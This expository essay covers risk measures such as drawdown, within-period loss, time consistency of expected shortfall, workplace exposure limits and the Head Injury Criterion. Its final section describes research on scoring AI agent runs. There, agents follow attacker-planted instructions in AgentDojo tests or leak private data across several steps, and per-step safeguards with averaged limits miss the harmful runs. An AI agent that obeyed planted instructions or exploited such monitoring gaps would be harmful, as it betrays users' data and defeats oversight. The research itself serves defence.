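Banks usually calculate value at risk and expected shortfall for the loss at the end of a period, such as a day or a year. These figures can miss a disaster in the middle of the period. Suppose a hospital has a full stock of blood on the first and last days of a month but runs out on the fifteenth. The stock at the end of the month looks fine, although patients may have died.

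A large enough financial loss can also prevent the recovery that would have made up for it. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014), in *On a Convex Measure of Drawdown Risk*, give the example of a portfolio whose owner may have to sell at the bottom of the market and miss the rise that follows.

### Drawdown

The *drawdown* at time $t$ is how far a value $V_t$ has fallen below its highest level so far, and the *maximum drawdown* is the largest such fall in the whole period:

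$$D_t = \max_{s \le t} V_s - V_t \qquad\qquad \text{maximum drawdown} = \max_t D_t$$

Here is an account at the end of each of ten months:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 120 | 110 | 90 | 105 | 130 | 125 | 80 | 115 | 140 |
| Highest so far | 100 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 130 | 140 |
| Drawdown | 0 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 50 | 15 | 0 |

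The account ends 40 higher than it started, but its maximum drawdown is 50. It never falls more than 20 below its starting value, so most of that 50 came from losing earlier gains.

Maximum drawdown depends on the order of the changes, unlike the mean, the total or the peak. The account's falls add up to 80, so if they had all come in a row, the maximum drawdown would have been 80, with the same final value.

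Drawdown adds no information if the harm can't be undone. A running total of severity scores never goes down, so the drawdown of a driver's record equals its total. Drawdown is useful for things that can recover, such as a stock of blood or a patient's health.

The maximum drawdown depends on one reading, so it has the same weaknesses as the peak. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2004), in *Portfolio optimization with drawdown constraints*, proposed a more flexible measure, *conditional drawdown-at-risk* (CDaR). It is the average of the worst $1-\beta$ of the drawdowns, where $\beta$ is a number that the investor chooses. For the account above:

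| $\beta$ | Drawdowns in the average | CDaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All ten | 12.5 |
| 0.5 | The worst five | 24 |
| 0.8 | The worst two | 40 |
| 0.9 | The worst one | 50 |

As $\beta$ rises, CDaR moves from the average drawdown to the maximum.

Quiet months dilute CDaR, as they do any average over a fixed share of a record. Another ten months at 140 would lower CDaR at $\beta = 0.8$ from 40 to 27.5.

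An investor choosing a plan has to consider many possible paths. A companion paper, *Drawdown measure in portfolio optimization*, extends the measure from a single path to many scenarios. *Conditional expected drawdown* instead takes the maximum drawdown of each path and averages it over the worst paths. Papanicolaou, Goldberg and Mahmoud (2023) write in *Minimum Drawdown Portfolios* that CDaR smooths drawdowns, whereas conditional expected drawdown measures only extreme risk.

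Averaging the worst paths can give a much larger figure than averaging the worst readings. Suppose there are twenty equally likely paths with ten monthly readings each. The value drops by 100 for one month on one path, and by 10 for one month on each of the others. The worst 5% of paths is the first one, so the conditional expected drawdown is 100. Averaging the worst 5% of all 200 readings instead gives (100 + 9 × 10)/10 = 19. A hospital that must not run out of blood even once should use the first figure.

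### Loss at the end and loss at any point

Kritzman and Rich (2002), in *The Mismeasurement of Risk*, distinguish the chance of a loss at the end of a period from the chance of one at any point during it. They argue investors should care about both. A manager may be fired as soon as a portfolio falls below a certain value. A borrower may break the terms of a loan if assets drop below a set level at any time before repayment. A hedge fund may face withdrawals that threaten its survival.

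In the simplest case, the second chance is exactly twice the first. Suppose a value moves as a random walk in continuous time, with no drift up or down and no jumps. Take some level below the starting value:

1. A path that ends below the level must have touched it on the way, because the value can't jump over it.
2. Once a path touches the level, a further fall is as likely as a rise, so it has a 50% chance of ending below the level.
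3. Half of the paths that touch the level therefore end below it, which means

$$P(\text{touching the level}) = 2 \times P(\text{ending below it})$$

A loss with a 5% chance at the end of the year has a 10% chance of occurring at some point during the year. If someone checks the value only once a month, the chance of seeing that loss is below 10%, because the value can dip and recover between checks.

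An upward drift increases the ratio because more of the paths that touch the level recover. The table shows the chance of being down by 20 for an investment whose yearly returns are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 15.

| Years | Down by 20 or more at the end | Down by 20 at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8% | 11.3% |
| 5 | 9.0% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 37.3% |
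| 20 | 3.7% | 40.0% |
| 40 | 1.0% | 40.9% |

As the holding period gets longer, the chance of being down 20 at the end rises at first, because one year leaves little time to lose that much, and then falls as the average gains build up. The chance of being down 20 at some point along the way can only rise. Kritzman and Rich say this pattern challenges the common belief that holding an investment for longer reduces its risk. The belief seems right for someone who can ignore every loss before the end, but not for someone who might be forced to sell after a loss.

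The distinction can change what an investor should do. Kritzman and Rich found that protecting a portfolio against currency movements barely changes the chance of a loss at the end of a long period but greatly reduces the chance of one along the way. *Within-horizon exposure to loss for dollar cost averaging and lump sum investing* reports that, for people investing in shares over five years, investing in instalments instead of all at once can cut the probability of a loss along the way from over 90% to under 50%. Part of that reduction presumably comes from having less money in the market in the early years, which also means smaller gains if prices rise.

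VaR and ES can also account for losses along the way. Mathys, Farkas and Vasiljević (2020), in *Intra-Horizon Expected Shortfall and Risk Structure in Models with Jumps*, apply both to the lowest point a position reaches during the period. For the random walk with no drift, this raises the 95% VaR from 1.64 to 1.96 standard deviations and the 95% ES from 2.06 to 2.34.

The within-period ES is also subadditive. Two positions may reach their lowest points at different times, so their combined low is never worse than the sum of the separate lows. The within-period VaR lacks this property, as does ordinary VaR.

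Real prices jump, so the factor of two is only a guide. Mathys and colleagues fitted models with jumps to American share prices and oil prices from 1995 to 2020. The within-period figures were higher than the usual ones even for very rare losses, and a few large jumps accounted for much of the risk.

### A plan that looks wrong halfway

A within-period measure still evaluates the whole period from its start, but a driver or an investor can often reconsider along the way. A way of making decisions is *time consistent* if the people who follow it go on to make the choices they planned. Decisions based on ES aren't always time consistent.

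*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives a two-stage example, restated here as harm on a delivery. The main road has a 90% chance of being open, in which case the delivery does no harm. Otherwise the driver reaches a barrier and has to choose between two detours. The depot judges plans by their 90% ES, the average harm in the worst 10% of cases.

| Detour | Harm if the driver takes it | 90% ES in the morning | 90% ES at the barrier |
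|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 20 for certain | 20 | 20 |
| Mountain | 40 with probability 0.1, otherwise 10 | 13 | 40 |

In the morning, the worst 10% of cases are those in which the road is closed. The mountain detour does 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 13 points of harm on average in those cases, so it is the better plan. At the barrier, the driver knows that the road is closed. The worst 10% of the remaining cases are those in which the detour does 40 points of harm, so the driver rejects it and goes through the village.

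The plan already allowed for a closed road, so nothing unexpected has happened. If drivers apply the 90% ES again at the barrier, the depot's true ES in the morning is 20, and it could never have achieved 13.

Neither expected harm nor the worst possible harm leads to such reversals. Expected harm favours the mountain both in the morning (1.3 against 2) and at the barrier (13 against 20), while the worst possible harm favours the village both times.

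### Three ways to apply ES over time

Gagne and Dayan compare three ways of using ES, which they call CVaR, for a series of decisions:

- *Fixed*: at every decision, the planner applies the same ES to everything that could still happen. This is what the depot did above, and it isn't time consistent.
- *Precommitted*: the planner judges everything from the start, and adjusts the share of worst cases along the way to keep to that judgement. At the barrier, the share rises from 10% to 100%, because every case with a closed road was in the original worst 10%. The driver therefore compares average harms and takes the mountain detour as planned.
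- *Nested*: the planner works backwards, calculating the ES of the last step, then the ES of the step before it with that result treated as a known harm, and so on. At the barrier the village scores 20 and the mountain 40, so the planner chooses the village from the outset.

If $X_1, X_2, X_3$ are the harms of three steps, the precommitted and nested scores at the start are

$$\text{precommitted} = \text{ES}(X_1 + X_2 + X_3) \qquad \text{nested} = \text{ES}\big(X_1 + \text{ES}(X_2 + \text{ES}(X_3))\big)$$

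where each inner ES depends on what has happened by then. The fixed score at the start is the same as the precommitted one. The two differ only later, when the planner using the fixed form starts again with the original share.

Precommitted and nested plans are both time consistent, but they can lead to very different behaviour. Gagne and Dayan simulated a program moving across a grid above a lava pit. Leaving the grid on the right earned 3 points, leaving on the left lost 2, and falling into the pit lost 15. Each move could slip down a row, and moves to the right slipped twice as often.

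At a share of 18%, the nested program gave up immediately and exited on the left. The fixed program headed right but turned back if it slipped. The precommitted program kept going right even from the row just above the pit, although it would have given up if it had started there. At much higher or lower shares, the three programs behaved more alike.

Precommitment has a serious drawback as a rule for preventing harm. The planner may have to take risks after bad luck that would be unacceptable at the start of a new plan, and it becomes more cautious after good luck. In a similar simulation in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), the precommitted program took a riskier path at first and then kept further from the pit.

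A depot manager has a good reason to choose the mountain detour if the depot's policy gives the lowest ES across all its deliveries. But people who live beside the mountain road face the same danger whatever the manager expected that morning.

### What happens as the sequence gets longer

Gagne and Dayan also examined what extra steps do to each score. In one example, each step gains a point with probability 90% and loses a point otherwise. With a share of 10%, the scores at the start are as follows, with higher being better:

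| Steps | Fixed or precommitted | Nested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.42 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −4 |

A longer sequence looks better when judged from the start, because several losses are unlikely to occur together. Nested ES scores every step as if it will turn out badly, so each step lowers the score by another point. But at shares above 20%, a single step has a positive score, and longer sequences look better under nested ES too.

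For independent acts, nested ES is the sum of each act's ES. Suppose a driver makes 200 deliveries, each with a 1% chance of a collision of severity 90, so the expected number of collisions is two. The 95% ES is 18 for one delivery, so the nested score is 3,600, equivalent to 40 collisions. The 95% ES of the total is about 489, equivalent to between five and six collisions.

Nested ES can also exaggerate a very unlikely danger. Gagne and Dayan extend the two-stage example with a worse outcome, equal to a harm of 70 on the scale used for the detours. It happens only if four events occur in a row, each with a 10% chance, so its probability at the start is one in 10,000. At each step, the bad event makes up the entire worst 10% of outcomes, so the nested score is 70. A nested planner would accept a guaranteed harm of 60 to avoid it.

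But the nested form isn't always the most cautious. In another of their examples, a reward of 1 lies at the end of a sequence, and each step has a 5% chance of ending everything before the reward. With a share of 10%, the values are:

| Steps to the reward | Chance of reaching it | Fixed or precommitted | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 90.25% | 0.025 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 0 | 0.125 |

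In a single step, a 5% risk of failure makes up half of the worst 10% of outcomes, so nested ES treats it as a 50% risk and halves the value at every step. If ES is instead applied once to the whole sequence, from the start, the value drops to zero as soon as the total chance of failure exceeds 10%. It stays at zero however many steps follow, so a fairly dangerous sequence gets the same score as a nearly hopeless one.

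With precommitment, caution also changes during the sequence. Suppose the planner starts with a share of 30% and each step has a 5% risk of failure. Failure at the first step would use up 5 of the 30 percentage points. If the first step goes well, the remaining 25 points are out of the 95% of cases that survived, so the new share is about 26%. After another safe step it is about 22%. The planner therefore treats the same 5% risk as 17% at the first step, 19% at the second and 22% at the third.

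It isn't clear which of these forms best describes people. Gagne and Dayan reanalysed the choices of 792 people in a two-stage game and found that, for about 40% of the players, a model with ES fitted better than one based on averages alone. The game was too simple to distinguish between the three forms.

### No single policy for every starting level

To precommit, the planner must know the right share at every point. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed a way to calculate the best plan by treating the current share as part of the situation. The result is a *risk-dependent policy*, a rule for choosing each act based on the current situation and share. Ideally, one such policy would work for any starting share.

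Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that this isn't always possible. They used an example from Hau and colleagues, who had already shown in 2023 that Chow's method could return a plan that wasn't the best. In the example, chance leads to one of two situations, and in one of them the planner has a choice of three acts:

| Share at the start | Share on reaching the choice | Best act |
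|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | Second |
| 50% | 50% | Third |
| 75% | 50% | First |

All three planners reach the same situation with the same share, but each needs a different act. A policy that depends only on the situation and the share selects the same act for all three, so it is wrong for at least two of them.

Godbout and Durand trace the failures of Chow's method to a related problem. The method calculates the share step by step, and for some policies no set of shares is consistent with both the acts chosen and the true worst cases. The calculated score then overstates how good the policy is.

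The proof doesn't rule out finding the best plan for a single starting share, which Godbout and Durand recommend. A depot that has settled on the worst 10% of cases doesn't need a policy that also suits a depot using the worst 25%.

An older method does this by tracking the harm so far instead of the share. It uses the formula that finds ES by minimising over possible reserves. Once the planner fixes the reserve, it minimises the expected harm above that reserve, and minimising an expected value doesn't cause the plan to reverse halfway. In the delivery example, the best reserve is 0, so the driver at the barrier compares expected harms of 13 and 20 and keeps to the mountain detour. The planner has to repeat the calculation for different reserves to find the best one. The method can also be slow because the harm so far has no fixed upper limit, while a share always lies between 0 and 1.

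## Exposure limits that combine an average with a peak

Workplace safety rules often limit both average and peak exposure, usually because the same hazard can injure people either slowly or suddenly. Aviation also combines a fleet average with extra limits for flights that carry a latent failure.

Noise is the clearest example of a hazard for which both the average and the peak matter. Years of moderately loud noise wear out the sensory cells of the inner ear. The sound of a gunshot or hammer blow can injure the ear mechanically, as *Impulse Noise Induced Hidden Hearing Loss, Hair Cell Ciliary Changes* explains. The resulting hearing loss may be sudden and irreversible, according to *WHO Environmental Noise Guidelines for the European Region*.

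### An eight-hour average of noise

Decibels are logarithmic, and every extra 10 dB means ten times the sound energy. To average a shift, engineers therefore convert the levels to energy, average that, and convert back. If a worker spends $t_i$ hours at level $L_i$, the eight-hour equivalent level is

$$L_{8h} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{1}{8}\sum_i t_i \, 10^{L_i/10}\right)$$

One hour at 96 dB in an otherwise silent shift gives an average of 87 dB, the same as eight hours at 87 dB. The calculation always divides by eight hours, however long the shift lasts, so extra quiet hours don't lower the result. The average is therefore a measure of total exposure on another scale.

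*Directive 2003/10/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) limits the daily noise level to 87 dB and the peak sound pressure to 140 dB. Both limits apply to the noise that reaches the ear under any hearing protectors. Lower "action values" start at a daily level of 80 dB. Where noise varies markedly from day to day, EU countries may let employers use a weekly average instead, provided they keep the risk to a minimum. A worker with four silent days could then have almost 94 dB on the fifth, which is about five times the sound energy that the daily limit allows.

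Suppose a machine bangs once in an otherwise silent shift, at a steady 150 dB for one millisecond. (This ignores frequency weighting, the adjustment for how strongly different pitches affect the ear.) Eight hours contain 28.8 million milliseconds, so the equivalent level is

$$150 - 10\log_{10}(28{,}800{,}000) \approx 75 \text{ dB}$$

The average is below even the lowest action value, although the bang is 10 dB over the peak limit. Fourteen such bangs would still leave the average just under 87 dB.

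### Three decibels or five

Doubling the sound energy adds 3 dB, so under an energy average, a worker may spend half as long in noise that is 3 dB louder. Engineers call this a 3 dB *exchange rate*. *Occupational noise exposure*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces, uses 5 dB for American workplaces. It allows eight hours at 90 dB, four at 95 dB and two at 100 dB. For a day with several noise levels, it divides the hours at each level by the hours allowed at that level and adds the fractions, as the Palmgren–Miner rule does with load cycles in metal. The sum must not exceed 1.

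NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace safety, recommends a limit of 85 dB over eight hours, with a 3 dB exchange rate. The table shows how long a worker may hear each steady level if the rest of the day is silent.

| Level | OSHA limit | EU limit | NIOSH recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 dB | 8 hours | 4 hours | 2½ hours |
| 100 dB | 2 hours | 24 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 115 dB | 15 minutes | 46 seconds | 28 seconds |

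The gap widens as the noise gets louder, because a 5 dB rate gives less weight to loud periods. For the single bang, OSHA's formula would give an eight-hour average of about 26 dB, roughly the level of a whisper. The rule only requires employers to include levels between 80 and 130 dB, so the bang might not be counted in the average.

Supporters of the 5 dB rate argue that breaks in the noise let the ear recover. NIOSH's *Criteria for a Recommended Standard* (1998) traces the rate to a 1960s committee that studied temporary hearing loss, measured two minutes after the noise. The committee assumed that noises with the same temporary effect do the same permanent damage, but later research could not confirm such a simple relationship. Other committees then simplified the criteria until a single 5 dB rate remained. Its supporters have repeatedly cited only one field study, of coal miners.

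NIOSH recommended a 5 dB rate in 1972 but later switched to 3 dB as field studies of workers' hearing increasingly supported the energy rule. However, animals' hearing partly recovers during quiet periods, and some older studies of forestry and mining workers found less hearing loss than the rule predicts. NIOSH responds that breaks in factories are noisier and less regular than those in laboratories, but it accepts that 3 dB may be somewhat cautious for truly intermittent noise. An allowance for real breaks would address this better than a 5 dB rate, which also permits 15 continuous minutes at 115 dB.

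Neither average limit prevents all hearing loss. NIOSH estimates that 40 years of exposure at its recommended limit of 85 dB would impair the hearing of 8% of workers, beyond those who would have impaired hearing anyway. Its 1972 estimate for OSHA's limit of 90 dB was 29%, though it used a slightly different definition of impairment.

### Where the 140 dB peak came from

The evidence for the peak limit is much weaker. The number dates from a 1966 report, and the hearing researcher W. Dixon Ward later called it "little more than a guess when it was first proposed". NIOSH cites experiments that put the critical level for chinchillas at 119 to 125 dB. Adding 20 dB for the lower sensitivity of human ears gives 139 to 145 dB, but the result depends heavily on that adjustment.

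NIOSH also argues that 140 dB is a reasonable ceiling because its average limit allows less than a tenth of a second at that level. This is less convincing for very short sounds, since a one-millisecond bang would use up only about 1% of the allowed time. Justifying a ceiling requires evidence that a single short sound can cause injury.

OSHA's rule says only that impulses "should not exceed" 140 dB, which NIOSH reads as advice rather than an obligation. Poland uses a stricter limit of 135 dB, according to *Selection of Level-Dependent Hearing Protectors for Use in An Indoor Shooting Range*, and Norway uses 130 dB, according to Arbeidstilsynet's *Section 2-2. Limit values for noise*. The sound pressure at 130 dB is about a third of that at 140 dB.

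The evidence is mixed on whether bangs below the ceiling do more harm than their energy would predict. NIOSH describes a Swedish study of more than 81,000 construction workers in which those exposed to impulsive noise lost more hearing than those exposed to continuous noise at the same average level. But in several studies of men working at drop forges and metal castings, the energy rule predicted hearing loss well. NIOSH recommends including impulses in the average and also keeping the ceiling.

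Newer studies measure how spiky a noise is with *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the sound pressure divided by the square of its average second power:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum s_i^4}{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum s_i^2\right)^2}$$

Steady random noise has a kurtosis of 3, and rare loud spikes raise the kurtosis. *The role of kurtosis and kurtosis-adjusted energy metric* found that, among metal workers with the same cumulative noise energy, a kurtosis above 10 more than doubled the odds of high-frequency hearing loss. *Construction Site Noise Exposure Assessment Using Binaural Measurements and Analysis* adds one proposed correction for kurtosis to the measured sound level.

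*Investigation of critical factors influencing the underestimation of hearing loss* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023) tested the standard energy model on 2,702 Chinese factory workers. The model underestimated their hearing loss by about 12 dB on average, and by more when the noise was spikier. But spikes explain only a small part of the gap. In the study's regression, raising the kurtosis, a measure of spikiness, from 3 to 100 adds less than 3 dB. The gap was also about 13 dB at 500 Hz, a low frequency at which the model predicts almost no damage from noise. Part of the gap may come from the comparison group, since the researchers corrected for age with hearing data from Americans.

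### Chemicals in the air

For airborne chemicals, regulators use three kinds of limit. The eight-hour average works like the noise dose. If a worker breathes concentration $C_i$ for $t_i$ hours,

$$\text{eight-hour average} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i C_i t_i$$

An average limit suits substances that cause harm through the amount a person takes in over months or years. For example, crystalline silica, a dust from cutting stone, scars the lungs over years. OSHA limits it to an average of 50 micrograms per cubic metre, with no separate short-term limit.

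A *short-term exposure limit* caps a worker's average exposure over any 15 minutes. ACGIH, an American association of industrial hygienists, recommends these limits for substances that can cause irritation, lasting tissue damage, or drowsiness that leads to accidents, even when the daily average is acceptable.

Formaldehyde needs both a daily limit and a short-term limit, because long exposure can cause cancer and a brief high concentration burns the eyes and throat. OSHA allows an average of 0.75 parts per million (ppm) over eight hours and 2 ppm over 15 minutes. If a worker breathes 10 ppm for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of the shift, the daily average is only 0.31 ppm, but the 15-minute exposure is five times the limit. A steady 1.5 ppm all day is within the short-term limit but is twice the daily one.

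A *ceiling* is a concentration that a worker's exposure should never exceed, even for a moment. It suits irritants and poisons that can injure someone before a 15-minute average has time to rise. Hydrogen chloride, which forms acid on contact with moisture in the airways, has an OSHA ceiling of 5 ppm.

Checking exposure against a ceiling requires an instrument that responds instantly. Where that isn't feasible, OSHA lets employers use a 15-minute average instead, so low readings within those 15 minutes can still offset a short peak. For example, the ceiling for hydrogen chloride is 5 ppm, but one minute at 60 ppm and 14 minutes with no exposure average 4 ppm, which is within the limit.

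The evidence behind these limits varies widely. OSHA took most of its chemical limits in 1971 from lists drawn up in the 1960s, and in 1992 a court struck down its attempt to update hundreds of them together. With three kinds of limit, regulators can match the rule to the type of injury, but the numbers may be out of date.

### Vibration and the fourth power

Drivers of tractors, diggers and lorries feel vibration through the seat, which can contribute to back pain. ISO 2631-1, the international standard for measuring this vibration, starts from the root-mean-square (RMS) acceleration. This is the square root of the average squared acceleration, calculated after giving more weight to the frequencies that affect the body most.

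The RMS value gives too little weight to occasional shocks, such as a wheel hitting a pothole. The standard warns that it may underestimate the effects when the peak is more than nine times the RMS value. It therefore offers additional measures, including the *vibration dose value*:

$$\text{VDV} = \left(\int_0^T a(t)^4 \, dt\right)^{1/4}$$

Here $a(t)$ is the weighted acceleration at time $t$ and $T$ is the length of the exposure. Raising the acceleration to the fourth power makes the shocks dominate the result. Because the formula adds over time without dividing by $T$, periods without vibration can't lower the result.

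Suppose a seat vibrates at a constant 0.3 m/s² for eight hours, and the driver also feels 20 shocks, each a constant 15 m/s² for a tenth of a second. The shocks raise the RMS value only from 0.30 to about 0.32 m/s², but they raise the VDV from 3.9 to 17.8.

European Directive 2002/44/EC requires employers to act at an RMS value of 0.5 m/s² or a VDV of 9.1, and it sets absolute limits at 1.15 m/s² and 21. The driver's shift is below the action value by RMS but well above it by VDV. The noise rules require both measures, but this directive lets each country choose which to use, and Britain chose RMS.

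The standard also recommends the additional measure when VDV divided by $T^{1/4}$ is more than 1.75 times the RMS value. The fourth power of that ratio is the kurtosis, so this happens when the kurtosis is above about 9.4. The studies of metal workers' hearing used a similar threshold of 10, although they calculated kurtosis over shorter periods.

Much of the evidence for the fourth power comes from laboratory experiments in which people rated their discomfort, which is an imperfect guide to injury. A later part of the standard, ISO 2631-5, deals with repeated shocks to the spine and uses the sixth power instead. It applies the Palmgren–Miner rule, which comes from the study of metal fatigue, to the bones of the back. Under the sixth power, one shock counts as much as 64 shocks of half the force, compared with 16 under the fourth power.

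### From the mean to the peak

The RMS value belongs to a family of averages called *power means*. For severities $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an exponent $p$,

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^p\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary mean and with $p = 2$ it is the RMS value. As $p$ rises, the largest severity dominates the sum, and $M_p$ approaches the peak. Here are the scores for the three example sequences:

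| Exponent | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mean) | 1.4 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 2 (RMS) | 6.4 | 2 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 23.9 | 2 | 28.4 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 2 | 44.5 |
| No limit (peak) | 90 | 2 | 60 |

A overtakes B at an exponent of about 1.25 and overtakes C at about 5.7. The noise rules are also equivalent to power means, in their case of sound pressure. The exponent is 2 for a 3 dB exchange rate and about 1.2 for OSHA's 5 dB rate. The dispute over exchange rates is therefore about how far to move from the mean towards the peak.

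A scorer can choose an exponent $p$ by asking how many acts at one severity are as bad as one act at another. A single act of severity $S$ counts as much as $(S/x)^p$ acts of severity $x$. With an exponent of 4, one act at 90 equals about five acts at 60, or about 66 million acts at 1. Enough discourtesies can still outweigh the collision in theory, but a driver could not commit that many in a lifetime.

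Padding still lowers a power mean, though more slowly than it lowers an ordinary mean. Adding $k$ harmless acts multiplies the score by $(n/(n+k))^{1/p}$. With exponent 4, adding 800 harmless acts to A lowers its score from 23.9 to 16.0, while the ordinary mean falls by four fifths. Halving the score would take 3,000 added harmless acts.

Dropping the division by $n$ stops the padding effect completely, as in the vibration dose value. The score becomes

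$$\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^4\right)^{1/4}$$

which is 90.0 for A, 7.5 for B and 106.7 for C. This rule does well on the four tests from the start. It rises whenever an act gets worse, ignores harmless acts, and rises by about 19% if the driver repeats the whole shift. Trivial acts can outweigh a grave one, but only in enormous numbers. It does need a ratio scale, because doubling an act's severity multiplies its contribution to the sum by 16.

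A single power mean can't fully replace separate limits, because one exponent has to describe both kinds of injury. It also lets them trade against each other, so a very quiet day can make up for one dangerous bang. Two limits don't allow that. A depot could set a limit of 500 on a shift's total and 50 on its peak, then divide each figure by its limit:

| Sequence | Total ÷ 500 | Peak ÷ 50 | Larger of the two |
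|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 |
| C | 1.58 | 1.2 | 1.58 |

A shift passes only if the last column is at most 1. B passes, A breaks only the peak limit, and C breaks both. The last column could also serve as a score, but it doesn't show that C breaks both limits.

Setting separate limits also assumes that the two injuries don't make each other worse, which isn't always true of noise. NIOSH describes animal studies in which very loud continuous and impulsive noise together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects, although the extra damage disappeared at the levels common in industry.

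### Searching for the worst moment of a crash

Car safety engineers use a score that looks for the worst stretch of an impact. The *Head Injury Criterion* (HIC) starts from the acceleration $a(t)$ of a crash-test dummy's head, in multiples of gravity (g), with time in seconds:

$$\text{HIC} = \max_{t_1 < t_2} \; (t_2 - t_1)\left[\frac{1}{t_2 - t_1}\int_{t_1}^{t_2} a(t)\,dt\right]^{2.5}$$

For every window from $t_1$ to $t_2$, the formula averages the acceleration, raises that average to the power 2.5 and multiplies the result by the length of the window. The score is the highest value for any window. According to UBC Wiki, the American limits are 700 for windows of up to 15 milliseconds and 1,000 for windows of up to 36 milliseconds.

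Suppose a 100-millisecond recording shows a dummy's head decelerating at a constant 80 g for 10 milliseconds and at 0 g for the rest. The window around the impact scores 572, while a window covering the whole recording would average 8 g and score only 18. The formula takes the highest-scoring window, so a longer recording can't lower the score. But if the head has an identical second impact 50 milliseconds later, the score stays at 572, because a 15-millisecond window can't include both impacts.

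The exponent comes from the Wayne State tolerance curve, which shows how much acceleration a head can survive for how long. Researchers based the curve on skull fractures in cadavers for the shortest impacts, and on animal experiments and human volunteers for longer ones. The curve fits a rule in which harm grows with duration times acceleration to the power 2.5, so halving the duration allows about 32% more acceleration. The limit of 700 is based separately on injury risk. IIHS, a crash-testing institute funded by American car insurers, equates it to an estimated 5% risk of severe injury.

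The 2009 IIHS rating guide considers the peak as well as the HIC, and a car may get a lower rating if the dummy's head hits a hard interior surface at more than 70 g. The American standard for instrument panels in the Code of Federal Regulations sets a limit that falls between an average and a peak. A test head may not decelerate at more than 80 g continuously for over 3 milliseconds. The United Nations regulation on frontal collisions also pairs its version of the HIC with a 3-millisecond measure. A contact of 150 g lasting 2 milliseconds would score 551 on the HIC and be too short to break the 3-millisecond limit, but its peak would be more than twice the IIHS threshold.

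The main criticism of the HIC is that it uses only linear acceleration and ignores rotation, which can injure the brain by stretching and shearing its tissue. In a side-impact test commissioned in 2019 by NHTSA, the American vehicle safety regulator, the driver dummy had a HIC of just 53. Its Brain Injury Criterion, which measures how fast the head rotates, was 0.81, where 1 marks a critical level. Mueller notes that American and Canadian rules limit linear acceleration, yet some researchers have suggested that the risk of head injury in crashes has been rising. That trend, if real, doesn't show that rotation is the cause. But a car can have an excellent HIC and still let the head rotate dangerously, and changing the HIC's exponent or time window wouldn't reveal the rotation.

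## Scoring the records of AI agents

Scoring an AI agent's acts one at a time can miss harm that comes only from a combination of acts. The Head Injury Criterion has a similar gap, as it misses some brain injuries because it leaves out rotation.

The record of an agent's run starts with a user's request and ends with the agent's reply. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes the steps in between as alternating actions and observations. An action is usually a call to a tool, such as a search engine or an email program, and an observation is whatever the tool returns. *EvoRiskBench* (Kuang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also records what the computer did, such as the programs it started and the network connections it made, because the agent's own log may not show every effect.

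*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that opens a private certificate, copies part of it into a note and, several steps later, emails the note to an outside address. Opening a private file and sending an email are each ordinary work. If a scorer gives each act a severity of 0, every scoring rule misses the harm, as with the harmless torturers. The scorer has to rate the email in light of what the agent read earlier, or score the run as a whole.

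Yu and colleagues constructed 80 such leaks and paired each one with a run that took the same steps but sent only public material. A safeguard that judged each act by itself stopped every leak but also every harmless run, because it could not tell the two emails apart without the earlier steps. A safeguard that saw those steps stopped every leak and let every harmless run through. The researchers designed the cases to show this difference, so the results don't measure how common such leaks are.

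### Harmful steps and harmful runs

Yu and colleagues also measured how misleading a score per act can be. They recorded 984 runs by each of two small language models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The runs came from AgentDojo, a set of tests in which an agent does an ordinary task but may come across instructions that an attacker has planted. They counted a run as harmful if it contained any of five kinds of event, such as a leak of private data or a payment the attacker wanted.

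The researchers then replayed the runs with a safeguard that could stop them early. They set it to keep the average harmful-step rate below a limit. A run's harmful-step rate is one divided by its number of acts if harm occurred, and zero otherwise.

| Model | Limit on the harmful-step rate | Measured rate | Harmful runs | Harmful runs with no safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
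| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

In three of the four cases, the rate was well within its limit while the share of harmful runs was the same as with no safeguard.

A short proof shows that a small rate is compatible with any share of harmful runs. Choose a limit $\alpha$ and a share $p$. Let every run have $K$ acts, where $K$ is at least $1/\alpha$, and let the last act be harmful in a share $p$ of the runs. Then

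$$\text{rate of a harmful run} = \frac{1}{K} \le \alpha, \qquad \text{rate of a harmless run} = 0$$

No run exceeds the limit, whatever $p$ is. With a limit of 5% and runs of 20 acts, 90% of the runs could be harmful, with one harmful act each, and the average rate would be only 4.5%. The dilution formula gives this average when each harmful run counts as 1.

The runs in the experiment were short. For Qwen2.5, dividing the measured rate by the share of harmful runs gives about 0.2, so a typical harmful run had about five acts. If the runs had been 200 acts long and 13.3% of them harmful, the rate would have been below 0.07%.

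Directly limiting the share of harmful runs kept that share within 5% or 10% on average, but meeting the 5% limit meant stopping almost every Qwen3 run.

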